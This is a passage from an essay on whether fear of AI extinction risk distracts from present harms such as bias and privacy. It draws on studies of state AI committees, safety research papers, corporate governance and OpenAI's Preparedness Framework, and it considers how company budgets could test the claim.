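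In 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, both as a claim about people's opinions and as a claim about the coalitions that influence policy. He thought that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were mostly unwilling to work together. Some risk proponents think that quarrels about bias have instead hurt their cause by making "safety" such an unpopular word in Washington that officials are slow to listen to warnings about extinction.

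State politicians in America seem to have been drawn more to AI's promise than to its dangers. By the time of Migineishvili and colleagues' study, 31 states had set up AI committees and 18 of these had published reports. The committees acknowledged both benefits and risks and called for responsible governance. But they emphasized the benefits more, and what they wrote about risks was often brief and vague, apparently more because of hope than fear.

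Research on AI safety shows a different kind of neglect. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers and found that only 28, or 1.3%, were about catastrophic risk. None of the papers named Black communities, although researchers elsewhere have documented harm to Black people from AI in health care, hiring and speech recognition. Most of the abstracts described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, rather than whom it hurts. Labels may explain part of this, since researchers usually publish work on such harms as "ethics". Still, with so few papers on catastrophic risk, it is hard to blame them for the neglect. A fascination with the machine itself seems a likelier cause, though Cegłowski might have objected to that just as much.

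Companies come closest to fitting his complaint. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), ethics and bias are far more prominent in influential academic research than in influential corporate research. Companies increasingly treat bias as a flaw in a model's personality that they can correct before release, and less as something to measure once people are using the product. But fear of superintelligence need not be the reason. Alignment research also helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful, because customers want a model that does what they ask, so even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to fund it.

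OpenAI's safety policy looks like better evidence that fear of catastrophe draws attention from present harms, but it neglects some severe dangers too. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the policy with a standard list of 24 categories of AI risk and finds that it gives low priority to testing for 21 of them. A policy on severe dangers will naturally leave out many ordinary ones, which a company can deal with elsewhere. But this policy also leaves out tests of whether a model could help develop autonomous weapons or powerful explosives, and it doesn't strictly require tests for any risk. A company obsessed with catastrophe would presumably have written a stricter policy.

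*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook the dangers of addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, suggests five reasons why some risks get more work than others. One is the law, because companies have to deal with whatever might bring a fine or a ban. Another is industry's influence over universities, which can't match its computers or salaries. The paper notes that others still need to test these explanations. If the legal explanation is right, a good privacy statute would shift a company's attention more than any change in its leaders' beliefs about superintelligence.

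### What the budgets would have to show

The obvious evidence would be what companies spend on each kind of risk, but none of them seems to publish it, and the figures would be easy to misread. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on privacy and bias and nothing on catastrophic risk. Its leaders then become afraid of superintelligence and raise the safety budget to $30 million, split equally between catastrophic risk and privacy and bias. A critic could call that a distraction because the share for privacy and bias fell from 100% to 50%, even though the amount rose from $10 million to $15 million.

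The fear has taken money from work on present harms only if the company would otherwise have spent the other $15 million on a problem such as privacy, rather than on advertising or a larger model. Researchers could get some idea of whether this happens by following many companies over several years and checking whether spending on present harms falls, compared with similar companies, after a leader begins to take superintelligence seriously. They would also have to count the leaders' own time, which budgets don't include and which may be what Cegłowski mostly had in mind.

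His claim about data might be easier to check. Researchers would need internal documents showing why a company kept recordings or messages it could have deleted, and whether anyone mentioned future AI as the reason. Companies rarely release such documents voluntarily. For example, the public learned how OpenAI's founders argued over control of the company largely because two of them ended up in court.
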